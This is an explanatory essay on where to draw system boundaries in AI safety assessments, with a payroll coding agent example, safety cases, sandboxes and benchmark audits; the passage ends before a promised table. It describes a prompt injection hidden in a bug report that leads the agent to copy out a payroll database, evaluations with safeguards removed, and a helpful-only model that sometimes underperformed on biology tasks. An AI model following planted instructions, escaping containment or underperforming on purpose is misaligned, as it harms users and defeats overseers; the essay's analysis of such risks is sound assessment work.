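# Where an AI system begins and ends: choosing what a safety assessment includes

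## What a system boundary is and what it decides

Every safety assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system has a system boundary, which separates what the assessor tests from what the assessor treats as surroundings. For a product built on a language model, the boundary can contain only the trained model, a very large set of numbers that turns text into further text. It can also include the software around the model, the people who use and supervise the product, the company that runs it and the members of the public it affects.

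The analyst chooses where to draw a system's boundary, because nothing in the product fixes it. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on a hazard analysis method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), define a system as a set of components that work together towards some goal, and stress that a system is an abstraction, a model in the mind of the viewer. They give the example of an airport, which an airline sees as check-in counters, ramps and taxiways, while the businesses inside it see shops and customers. Both views are valid, but if the purpose is left unstated, two people can use one word for different sets of parts without noticing.

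In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers examined a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" in that claim meant the language model alone or also its surrounding software, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

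### A coding agent and its parts

A company that sells payroll software might buy access to a language model from a supplier and use it to build a coding agent, a program that fixes bugs in the company's code. An engineer gives the agent a bug report. The software around the model, called the scaffold or the harness, combines the report with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, then sends the resulting text to the model. The model responds with a request, such as to open a file. The scaffold checks that the agent has permission, opens the file, adds its contents to the text and sends everything back to the model. This loop, which *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes similarly, repeats until the model returns a final answer. A human reviewer then accepts the changed code or sends it back.

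An assessor could examine any of the following:

- the model, meaning the trained parameters and architecture, which keep nothing from one run to the next;
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every request (in the small research prototype of *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) they take 33 lines and cover the agent's role, tools, permissions and stopping rules);
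- memory, the notes that the scaffold saves and feeds back in later runs;
- tools, the programs the model can call, whose number ran from 4 by default to 34 across the five agents compared in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026);
- permissions, the rules on which commands run freely, which need a person's approval and which never run;
- an output filter that scans the agent's changes for passwords and bank details;
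- logs of each request and action;
- the human reviewer;
- the company's release rules, which determine when new code goes to customers and who may stop it;
- the supplier, who trains the model and replaces it with newer versions;
- the customers, who pay their staff with the help of this code;
- strangers whose systems the agent can reach over the internet, such as the volunteers who maintain a public software library.

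The items between the model and the reviewer vary greatly between products, and an assessor who looks only at the model would not see these differences. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and sorted each scaffold into the same seven subsystems, one of which covers safety and permissions. In the smallest scaffold, about 100 lines long, that subsystem consists of limits on cost and the number of steps. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, it combines policy rules, a second language model that reviews requests for approval, and isolation by the operating system.

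Each item on the list is a component, and a component may be a system in its own right. A coding agent's tool layer, for example, usually has a registry that lists the tools, a router that sends each request to the right tool, and an executor that runs the tool. An interface is a point where information, control or material passes between two components or across the boundary. The model's request to the router crosses an interface, and so does the changed code shown on the reviewer's screen. The second interface is easy to forget. The reviewer judges what the screen displays and may never see the files and web pages that the agent read while working on the code. The environment is everything outside the boundary that can still affect the system or be affected by it.

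A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Here it might be that the bank details of several thousand employees reach a thief. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the environment. Suppose the agent holds a password to the live payroll database while it reads bug reports that anyone can submit. That is a hazard, although no harm has yet occurred and perhaps none will. The loss also requires a stranger who hides an instruction in a bug report telling the agent to copy the database out. Leveson and Thomas draw the same distinction with a nuclear power plant. Its engineers can control the release of radioactive material, which is the hazard; they cannot control the wind, which helps determine whether anyone dies. (Hence their advice to draw the line around what designers control.)

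If the boundary includes only the model, the dangerous state is outside the assessed system, because the scaffold stores the passwords. An analyst who applies the definitions strictly then has nowhere to record that state.

### Four nested scopes

The possible boundaries for the payroll agent are numerous, but most fall near one of four, each of which contains the one before it.

| Scope | What it adds in the payroll example | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
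|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained parameters and architecture | Does the model write code with known security flaws when it gets a plain request? | Can the agent reach the live payroll database? |
| Model with scaffold and safeguards | System prompt, memory, tools, permissions, output filter, logs | Does an instruction hidden in a bug report make the agent leak a password while the filter is on? | Would the reviewer notice a harmful change? |
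| That system with its users and overseers | Engineers who assign work, human reviewer | What share of deliberately planted faults does the reviewer catch? | Will managers keep the review compulsory when a release is late? |
| The whole with its organisation and affected public | Release rules, supplier, customers, strangers | Who can halt the agent, how fast, and who bears the harm if nobody does? | Would the same model be safe in another company's hands? |

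Published schemes draw the boundaries a little differently. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) has three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, a capability test can indicate whether a system tends to produce false statements, but testing whether those statements mislead anybody requires human participants, and their effect on society must be evaluated at the systemic layer. The scheme has no separate layer for the scaffold, which matters little for a chatbot that only produces text but a great deal for an agent that runs commands. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) focuses instead on the distinction between model and system. It gives the example of a car that parks itself. Good results for the model that recognises objects do not make the car safe, because the car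 must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

Some analyses place the boundary between two rows of the table. For example, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, put it at the edge of the developer's organisation and treated society as a stakeholder one level up. The nesting also has no natural end. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, point out that an AI system together with its monitors and verifiers may become the system that needs assurance at the next level. If the payroll company adds a second AI model to watch the first, somebody has to assess whether the two are safe together. Laws and standards draw their own boundaries by defining "model" and "system".

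### Failures, credit and evidence

The choice of boundary determines which failures an assessment can find. In the hidden-instruction example, the model follows instructions in the text it receives, as its training encouraged it to. The permissions let the agent read the database because some repairs require it. The filter scans changed code for passwords but doesn't check outgoing web requests, which are outside its specification. Each part meets its specification when tested alone, but the data still leaks. Leveson and Thomas argue that analyzing parts separately works only if they behave the same alone as they do in the whole system, and if their interactions can be analyzed in pairs and the results combined. In one of their cases, a rental company in Washington state had cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with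 their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No part of any car had failed, and a test on dry land would have found the device working correctly.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, apply this reasoning to AI supply chains, where the effects of several firms' components can compound. They propose auditing this compounding, which they call the cascade, as well as the model. A wider boundary makes it possible to find such failures, but someone still has to test the components together.

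The boundary also determines which safeguards the assessment can count. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the model's parameters, so it counts at every scope. The output filter counts from the second row of the table onwards, the reviewer from the third, and the release rules only in the last. An assessor can still mention a safeguard outside the boundary, but must label it an assumption of use, because otherwise the assessment would rely on a protection that nobody has tested. An assumption of use is a condition about the system's surroundings that must hold for the evidence to apply.

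Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, met this difficulty when they tried to reuse the DeepMind safety case for RobotCorp, an invented robotics company that wants a Gemini-based agent to write code for its robots. DeepMind had presented its argument as one from inability, meaning that the model could not do the harm. But part of the reasoning relied on the oversight that DeepMind's own staff are under, and Barrett and colleagues conclude that the argument was arguably one from control, in which surrounding checks contain the model. A customer who buys the model does not get that oversight. DeepMind had made its claim for internal deployment only, so the problem arises when someone applies the claim to use outside the company.

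The boundary also decides who must produce evidence. Xia and colleagues list the parties along the supply chain, from the producer of a model through providers, partners and deployers to users and "affected entities", and complain that producers' internal evaluations tend to leave the others out. In the payroll example, the supplier knows how it trained and tested the model, while the company knows which permissions it granted and how long its reviewers spend on a change. If the boundary encloses only the configured agent, the company must answer for the configuration and take the model on trust. RobotCorp is in this position, because Barrett and colleagues place the configured agent inside its boundary, and the safety case relies on the base model as supplied without assuring it.

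They want suppliers to close the gap, as component suppliers do in other safety-critical markets. A supplier would state the conditions under which its safety claim holds and what those conditions require of the buyer, describe the known ways the model fails or can be attacked, and publish capability results for an identified configuration. They say the developers of the most advanced models do not currently offer such documents.

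Widening the boundary to include the organisation moves the burden again, onto the company's own managers, who would have to show that the release rules work under pressure. They would have little practice to draw on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that audits of system safety and organisational safety are not common in AI. Strangers may bear the loss, but they hold hardly any of the evidence and have no contract entitling them to ask for it.

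### The assessed system and the walls of the test

The environment where an assessor runs the tests has its own boundary, separate from that of the system being assessed. The payroll company might run its agent in a sealed container with a copy of the code, a fake payroll database and no internet connection. The container keeps the trial from doing damage. It holds the fake database, which nobody is assessing, while the assessed system may include a human reviewer who works outside the container.

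Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, separate these things formally. They describe a sandbox, their word for a bounded and instrumented test environment, as S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). U is the system under test, E is the model of its environment and B is the boundary of the sandbox. C stands for the inputs and disturbances the experimenter can vary, M for measurement, I for the means of intervention, A for the evidence the test leaves behind and R for the remaining risk. In the payroll trial, U is the agent, E includes the fake database and B is the container wall. In their own example, a warehouse robot on a test stand, U is the robot's controller and B consists of a fenced work area and a separated network.

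The terms "sandbox" and "harness" can be confusing because each has two meanings. Codex CLI's own safeguards include a sandbox, which is part of the product, unlike the sandbox that evaluators put around it. Barbaste and colleagues distinguish an agent harness, which wraps a model to make it act, from an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to run it through tasks.

Confusing the boundaries can cause harm as well as misunderstanding. Lu (2026) explains in *Safe AI Evaluation* that evaluators sometimes relax a safeguard to see behaviour it would otherwise suppress. The payroll company, for example, might switch off its permission checks to learn what the agent would try without them. If those checks were also the only thing keeping the agent off the internet, switching them off would also give it internet access. Lu therefore recommends nested containment, in which safeguards inside the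 sandbox may be removed while an outer layer stays in place, out of reach of any agent inside. The same precaution applies to agents that help with the evaluation by preparing tasks or checking results, since they may also behave unsafely. A test can harm organisations that do not train, evaluate or host the model, and shutting an agent down may not undo changes it has already made to their systems.

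The sandbox also limits what a good result shows. If an agent sends no data out of a container that has no internet connection, the container may be the reason. Singh and colleagues argue that a test shows that system U had some property in the scenarios actually run, in sandbox S and under a set of assumptions, and that a conclusion about deployment follows only as far as those assumptions justify it. They group the assumptions under fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance. They also add a weakest-link rule, under which the weakest kind of evidence that a claim needs limits how strong the whole claim can be. If the claim is that the payroll agent will not leak data once it is online, and no trial gave it a connection or a realistic imitation of one, a thousand more bug reports in the sealed container will not raise that limit.

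## Arguments for assessing the model, the system or the whole setting

Large AI developers put much of their safety effort into the model itself. They train it to refuse harmful requests and, before release, have people attack it to look for failures (red teaming). In *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) objected that this effort can achieve only so much. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model alone, because the answer depends on the setting in which someone uses it. The dispute since then has been partly about where safety measures should go and partly about what a test of a model reveals about a product built on it.

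### Misuse and the missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades the victim to click a link or open an attachment. They ran small tests and found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to one person from public information. But the text of such an email is ordinary. It might tell the recipient that a project deadline is close and that they need to open a document. The malicious part is the document or the web page behind the link, and the criminal has no reason to show either to the model. A marketing department could ask for nearly the same text, so a developer would have to stop a model from writing emails at all to stop it from writing phishing emails.

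The same reasoning applies to any request that serves good and bad purposes equally well. A refusal rule that depends only on the text that reaches the model must treat a marketer and a criminal alike if they send identical text, so it either refuses the marketer or helps the criminal. More training can only trade one mistake for the other, because the model never receives the fact that distinguishes the two people. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its refusal training, are a different problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, but a criminal can get help writing a phishing email without using one.

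They make a similar argument about disinformation. In research they cite, true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false content did. A model that never produced a false sentence could still summarise real news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context afterwards.

The essay's argument is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor limit it mainly to misuse, in which they include cheating on homework. They think it also applies, less strongly, to many cases of bias, accidents and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads), but they do not develop this point. They agree that studying models makes sense for faulty legal or medical advice. They also allow exceptions within misuse. They say developers should train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, because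 such images are harmful however they are used, and they put copyrighted text that a model has memorised in the same category.

The essay first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as an exception. A correction withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. The correction adds that many developers refuse all requests for nude images anyway, which it calls a worthwhile trade, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. So building a refusal into a model may be sensible even when the model lacks the decisive fact, provided that little is lost by refusing everyone. How much is lost has to be estimated for each type of request.

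For the remaining cases, they want defences where attackers use the model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also review accounts after the fact. This is easier than judging a single request, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes at the attack itself. They admit that such defences put a heavy burden on everyone else. The public has to learn, for instance, that a realistic video is no longer proof that something happened.

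Tests of models are still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor learned by testing models that models write good phishing emails, and they want red teaming to continue as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Their argument shows only that a model passing its refusal tests is not enough to establish that criminals cannot use the product, and it applies only to requests whose harmful and harmless versions look the same.

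The premise about missing context has also weakened for agents, because they read files, web pages and notes from earlier runs before they act. If someone tells the payroll agent to copy the database to an unknown address, the agent has far more context for judging the request than a chatbot asked to write an email. But an adversary can still choose what the agent reads and give a false story with the request. Checks outside the model have to provide facts that are hard to forge, such as a customer's verified employer.

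### Which measures belong in the model

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied within two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024). He accepts several of the essay's points but rejects its general claim. He thinks some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the deployment, and that deciding between them takes skill and care. He considers blanket statements that exclude one level or the other unhelpful.

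The two positions are closer than they appear from their titles. Narayanan and Kapoor ask at what level a safety question has an answer, while O'Keefe asks at what level a developer should act, and a person could agree with both. Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions are the kind of case O'Keefe has in mind. The two sides still disagree about how common such cases are, but neither has counted them.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download, and this large group of cases supports O'Keefe's view. The developer has no control over the software that others put around the downloaded model. Output filters, account bans and request logs stay on the developer's servers. Whatever the developer trained into the model, or left out of the training data, goes with the download, although later users can undo some of it with further training. The model is therefore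 almost the only place where the developer can act.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that assessors should compare a release with what attackers can already do. They use "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds to that from existing models and other technology. In early 2024, they and a larger group of researchers judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. Developers now report models with strong skills in writing exploits, so applying the judgement on software flaws to current releases would require repeating the analysis.

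Other publications consider where to intervene without favouring one level. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* endorses many of the criticisms of model-centred governance, but it aims to provide a framework for comparing sites of intervention, including data, models, applications and policies. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, covers its members' model-level and system-level measures together. It excludes organisational security, risk governance and safety culture, so its scope does not extend to the organisation.

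### Tests with the safeguards removed

Developers test models without filters and account checks, even when the public will only use the model with them, because a refusal hides what the model could have done. A tester who asks for a dangerous procedure and is refused learns how the system responds to that request, but not whether the model knows the procedure. The developer needs to know both, since safeguards sometimes fail and how strong they should be depends on what the model could do without them.

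Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 presents the two kinds of evidence together. A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before a release. The two products share the same weights. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of vetted partners who defend critical software. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers, programs that detect when a request concerns topics such as cybersecurity or biology. A request that triggers a classifier goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in the consumer apps, but is blocked by default in the programming interface for developers.

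On tests of skills such as writing software exploits, Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 produces much of its output on these tests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so an assessor measuring how well "the model" attacks software would find two correct scores. Fable 5's score measures the capability available to the public while the classifiers work, and Mythos 5's score measures the capability that the classifiers block.

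Anthropic states that the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons. It still judges that the model is below its threshold for novel weapons, which the model would cross if it could replace the few world-leading specialists such a project now needs. Anthropic calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. The public safeguards don't rule out the risk, it argues, because a highly capable state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights, which would come without the classifiers. Tests of Fable 5 alone therefore could not have supported Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic doesn't believe that such attackers are currently prioritising this, and it rates the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as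 low, though higher than for any of its previous models.

Unlike some safeguards, refusal training can't be switched off, because it is part of the model's parameters. A tester who wants to remove it needs a separate version of the model. Anthropic calls this version "helpful-only" and used an early one for red teaming, trials with human participants and automated tests on known biological weapons. It did not directly compare this version with the final Mythos 5, but expects their risky capabilities to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version still showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was minor.

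Several of these tests drew a wide boundary, although the phrase "unsafeguarded model" suggests the narrowest one. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist outscored all three pairs with a plant disease specialist, on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. The exercise measured the model together with skilled people, and removed only the safeguards. It had six pairs and no group working without the model, so it cannot show how much the model contributed to the result. Still, testing the bare model on written questions would have been even less informative about what such a team can do.

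Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that information about making pathogens is readily available on the internet, and that the hard parts are materials, laboratory work and spreading the agent. In a trial on chemical agents, Anthropic gave seven chemists with doctorates access to the model and three others only the internet, and reports significant uplift for those with the model. This weakens the point about information being available online. However, the participants produced plans on paper, and Anthropic notes that the model could not solve some problems of physics and scaling. The point about laboratory work therefore still holds, at least in part.

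Tests without safeguards leave other questions open, and the same system card gives examples. Anthropic found that the model had got worse in some respects at responding to users who talk about suicide and self-harm. It largely corrected this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer product. Companies that build their own products on the model write their own system prompts, so the correction may not protect their customers. Release to the general public also added risks that the restricted product does not carry, even though both products use the same weights and the public one has more safeguards. Because people everywhere can use Fable 5, Anthropic had to consider whether the model might act against its users' interests inside other AI developers or major governments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models released in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude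 Mythos 5.1, again describes one model in two forms with different safeguards.

### The best score over all systems

A language model on its own is a function that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text. It produces nothing until someone supplies a prompt and a rule for choosing among those pieces. Every published score for a model is therefore the score of some system built on it, and developers work hard to find a system that scores well. Let m be a model, Sys(m) the set of all systems that someone could build on it, and φ(s) the score of system s on some test. The reported score is then approximately the highest that any of these systems reaches:

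φ_reported(m) ≈ max φ(s), taken over all s in Sys(m).

Consider three systems that use the same model to do arithmetic. One must give its answer at once, another reasons step by step first, and a third reasons step by step and has a calculator. They will get different scores, and a developer who wants to advertise the model will report the best that the rules of the test allow. (A mathematics test usually forbids the calculator, which shrinks the set over which the developer maximises.)

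No developer can try every system. If testers try n of them, s₁ to sₙ, they obtain the best score in a part of the set, and the best in a part can never exceed the best in the whole:

max φ(sᵢ), for i from 1 to n, ≤ max φ(s), over all s in Sys(m).

Suppose testers build three agents on the same model and measure what share of planted security holes each can exploit. If the agents exploit 20, 35 and 50 per cent (invented numbers), the testers may conclude that the model can support an agent that exploits at least half. Someone else may later add a better debugging tool and reach 70 per cent. The testers' result is still correct as a lower estimate, and is wrong only if they presented it as a limit. When each score comes from a few runs, luck can affect it, and the highest of many scores tends to overstate the true score of the system that achieved it. Testers should therefore run the highest-scoring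 agent again on fresh tasks.

One success is strong evidence that a dangerous capability exists, but repeated failures are only weak evidence that it does not. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, draw the same lesson from the study of animals, where researchers repeatedly concluded that an animal lacked an ability when in fact their method was at fault. Arguments from inability, such as the one Google DeepMind made for Gemini 2.5 Pro, need an upper limit on what any system built on the model could do, but tests establish only a lower limit. Developers therefore have to argue further, for example that they tried harder than any likely attacker would, or that the best result fell far below the dangerous level.

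A developer may also stop the search early out of self-interest, since it wants a high score on a coding test but may prefer a low one on a hacking test. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a developer gains nothing by building the most powerful hacking system it can on its own model. If it succeeds, it will have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that people can use for attacks, which it may be unable to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that outside parties with better incentives lead this kind of red teaming. Anthropic reports that, in its chemistry tests, users with more expertise got more capability from the model, which suggests that the effort put into testing matters.

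One consequence of the formula conflicts with the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The highest score over all systems that anyone could build on m depends only on m, because the maximum already covers every scaffold. In that sense, worst-case capability is a property of the model, even though testers can only approach it by building systems. This is a good reason to test models before release, when most of the systems that will use them do not yet exist. But worst-case capability gives no information about how any one of those systems will behave with its safeguards in place.

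### One model in two clinics

That remaining question, how a particular product will behave, is the subject of a more formal argument. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a product in use as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M stands for the model's weights, S for the scaffold (prompts, memory, document retrieval, user interface and tools) and C for the deployment context, meaning the users, the type of task and the arrangements for oversight. Alignment, in their title, is roughly the degree to which an AI system does what its users and designers want and need.

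In a hypothetical example, two clinical products use the same model. Product A's software passes a clinician's question straight to the model and returns the first response. Product B's software makes the model collect the patient's history, current medicines and known allergies before it recommends anything. When someone asks about an interaction between two drugs, Product A answers the question as asked. Product B lists the missing patient information and makes no recommendation until it has that information.

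Suppose an assessor examines only the model, however thoroughly. The findings are the same for both products, since M is the same, but the products behave differently because f(M, S_A, C) is not equal to f(M, S_B, C). No rule based only on findings about M can give the right answer for both. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available data fit more than one value of it, as evidence about M does for B here. The assessor can draw conclusions about B from this evidence only by holding S and C fixed or by showing that they make no difference.

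The argument is valid, but it shows only that model evidence does not determine a single value of B. Model evidence can still narrow the range. If the model knows nothing about either drug, and product B gives it no reference work to consult, collecting the patient's history will not produce good advice. For capabilities, the maximum over Sys(m) is the upper end of the same range. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept most of this. They say that model-level evidence remains useful for what it measures, and that they are criticizing the inference from it to claims about deployment.

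They go too far when they state how much the evidence does support. They distinguish four levels of claim: about the model, about its responses to fixed inputs, about its conduct over an interaction and about the deployed system. They propose that evidence at one level provides only an upper bound for claims at the levels above it. That would hold only if scaffolds and contexts could never improve on the bare model, but in their own clinical experiment the surrounding software makes the behaviour much better. A low score for the model's first response therefore doesn't limit how well deployment B can behave.

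### Sixteen benchmarks and 180 transcripts

Because the clinical example is hypothetical, Vishwarupe and colleagues also needed evidence on whether existing tests already cover what S and C change, and whether changing S makes a difference in practice.

To assess coverage, they audited benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Two trained coders from outside the team read the documentation of ten well-known alignment benchmarks and one that tests AI judges, and later of five more. They scored each benchmark on eight dimensions of interaction, such as how a model handles vague requests, how well it remembers what a user said earlier, and how the user and system divide the work when something goes wrong. They gave a score of 0 if the benchmark did not measure the dimension, 1 if it measured it partly or incidentally, and 2 if it measured it explicitly. The coders agreed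 on 120 of the 128 scores. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.87.

All sixteen benchmarks scored 0 on verification support, which covers anything that helps a user check an answer, such as sources or a statement of what the model is unsure about. Fifteen scored 0 on process steerability, the user's control over how the model reaches its answer. The exception was τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools under a company's rules, which scored 1. Four benchmarks focused on interaction, but they measured largely different things, so their scores do not support a general conclusion.

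Taking tasks from real conversations did not solve the problem. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million logs of people talking to chatbots, but it scores a single response against a checklist, and it received 0 on six of the eight dimensions. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, where users hold conversations and vote on the answers. It lost three of the four points that Chatbot Arena had earned because it kept only the questions from those conversations.

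The audit has limits that affect how strongly it supports its main finding. The coders assessed what each benchmark scores and tested no models. Vishwarupe and colleagues took the eight dimensions from research on how people work with computers, and they concede that a list from machine learning safety research would have produced a different audit. When a score was in doubt, they used the lower one. For HELM, one of the sixteen benchmarks, one coder gave a 1 for verification support because HELM includes measures of explanation. The other gave a 0 because those measures serve researchers rather than users, and 0 became the final score. The finding that verification support is completely absent depends on that decision, but finding it almost absent would support the same argument.

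Their experiment tested three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, on fifteen prompts under four different system prompts. One was a plain chatbot prompt. The others told the model to clear up vague points first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to add material that would help the user check the answer. Five of the fifteen prompts concerned medicine, five law and five technical problems. Twelve left out information that a good answer needs, and the other three were complete, as a control. This gave 60 transcripts for each model and 180 in all. Two coders scored the transcripts from 0 to 2 on three of the eight dimensions, without knowing which system prompt had produced each one. Where they disagreed, the lower score counted.

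The average scores for verification support on the twelve incomplete prompts were as follows.

| Model | Plain prompt | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The instruction to help the user check raised all twelve Claude Opus 4.7 transcripts to the top score but did not change GPT-4o's average. Llama 4 Scout did best under the plain prompt, though the differences between its prompts could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The plan-and-confirm prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's steerability score from 0 to 1.50, while Llama 4 Scout scored 0 on steerability in all 60 transcripts, including those in which the system prompt told it to propose a plan and wait.

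In this paper, the effect of the scaffold (S) depended on the model (M), so an assessor who measures that effect on one model cannot assume it will be the same on the next. The payroll company might write a system prompt that makes its agent list every untested assumption for the human reviewer, and confirm that it works. When the supplier replaces the model, the same prompt may do nothing, so the company will have to test it again. The model also matters more than the paper's title might suggest, because a person can't predict what the scaffold will do without knowing which model is inside.

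The evidence for anything broader is thin. Each average in the table rests on twelve transcripts. The experimenters changed only the system prompt, not the tools, memory, document retrieval or deployment context. No user took part, so the scores show whether checking aids appeared in the answers but not whether people would have used them. The agreement between coders looks high partly because they discussed a first round of scoring, tightened the definitions and then scored the same transcripts again. Vishwarupe and colleagues also print example conversations with GPT-4o about a blood pressure drug to illustrate the four prompts. Under the fourth prompt, GPT-4o supplies the checking aids that the blinded test hardly ever found in its answers. The paper labels these conversations as illustrations from outside the study, but the contrast suggests that results for GPT-4o may vary with details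 of the set-up.

They claim in their abstract that the gap in verification support cannot be closed at the model level, which goes beyond their data. Nobody in the study tried to close it there, for instance by training a model to state its assumptions. Llama 4 Scout's score of 1.25 under the plain prompt is evidence against the claim, since it shows that a model can offer a fair amount of this support without special instruction. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a score from one scaffold does not predict the score from another.

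Vishwarupe and colleagues also answer the practical objection that only tests of models are cheap, repeatable and comparable between laboratories, since nobody can compare results from deployments if every deployment is unique. They reply that current practice makes results comparable but less valid, and suggest that laboratories agree on a few fixed scaffolds and test every model in each. They would also replace the statement "model M is aligned" with a statement that model M under scaffold S in context C scored X on certain dimensions, and would let researchers write "not measured" wherever that is true. Fixed scaffolds would make models comparable, but a company with a different scaffold would still have to run its own tests.

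### The people and institutions around the system

Vishwarupe and colleagues use the single letter C to represent users, tasks and oversight. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind had divided up that part of the problem three years earlier in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. Their three layers (capability, human interaction and systemic impact) differ in what the evaluator examines.

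At the capability layer, the evaluator examines the AI system and its technical parts, including training data and filters. Tests here can measure how often a system makes factual errors or reproduces stereotypes, and whether it performs worse in some languages. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator studies people using the system, preferably in a real setting such as a hospital. The evaluator can ask whether people rely on it too much, whether it works better for some groups than for others, and how easily someone can use it maliciously. Some effects appear only after repeated use. At the layer of systemic impact, the evaluator looks at society, the economy and the natural environment. An effect too small to detect in one person may be visible across millions, and some effects, such as people's writing becoming more alike, exist only at that scale.

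Weidinger and colleagues draw on safety engineering. Engineers once assessed each part of an installation for its own failures and added up the results. That approach worked for constrained industrial processes but fails where software and people interact with great freedom. Whether a capability leads to harm depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and under what conditions. They call capability evaluation critical because it can warn of harm early, but insufficient by itself. Evaluators can work at all three layers at once, and the layers influence each other. For example, the opinions of the people who label training data influence the system's capabilities.

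To see how much of this was already being done, they collected every evaluation of social and ethical risk known to them and their reviewers up to 10 October 2023. They included papers and reports that contained a test or evaluation method and described the results of applying it to a generative AI system. They then sorted the evaluations by type of harm, type of output and layer. Most were in the capability layer, and few addressed human interaction or systemic impact. Three quarters dealt with text output. They found four for audio and none for video.

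Coverage was uneven even where there were many evaluations. The collection contained 83 evaluations of representation harms, in which a system misrepresents or demeans a group of people. Of these, 60 covered only text, and 17 per cent dealt with binary gender and occupational bias. Age, religion, disability and social class received little or no attention.

This survey describes the field as it stood three years ago, before coding agents were widely used, and the researchers did not claim it was complete. There seems to be no later count using the same scheme. The 2026 audit by Vishwarupe and colleagues covers sixteen benchmarks, chosen for their influence and relevance, and assesses them on different dimensions, so it cannot show whether the share of evaluations that involve people has risen or fallen. It does show that prominent benchmarks lacked verification support, which matters only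 when a person is using the system.

Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the layers by importance, and the scarcity of evaluations at the outer layers doesn't prove that those layers matter more. Such evaluations are scarce partly because they are difficult. The surrounding systems are complex and noisy, and the direct effects of a new product may not be known until people have started to use it. Whoever decides to release the product must do so before then. They can have results on capability and perhaps some trials with users, but for the effects on society they must rely on forecasts and on what happened with comparable technologies.

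## What narrow and wide scopes gain and lose

An assessor who tests only the model can repeat the test cheaply and compare the result with another model's. Testing the product together with its users gives a better idea of what will happen in practice, but it costs more and the results go out of date sooner. The table compares the four scopes for the payroll company's coding agent.

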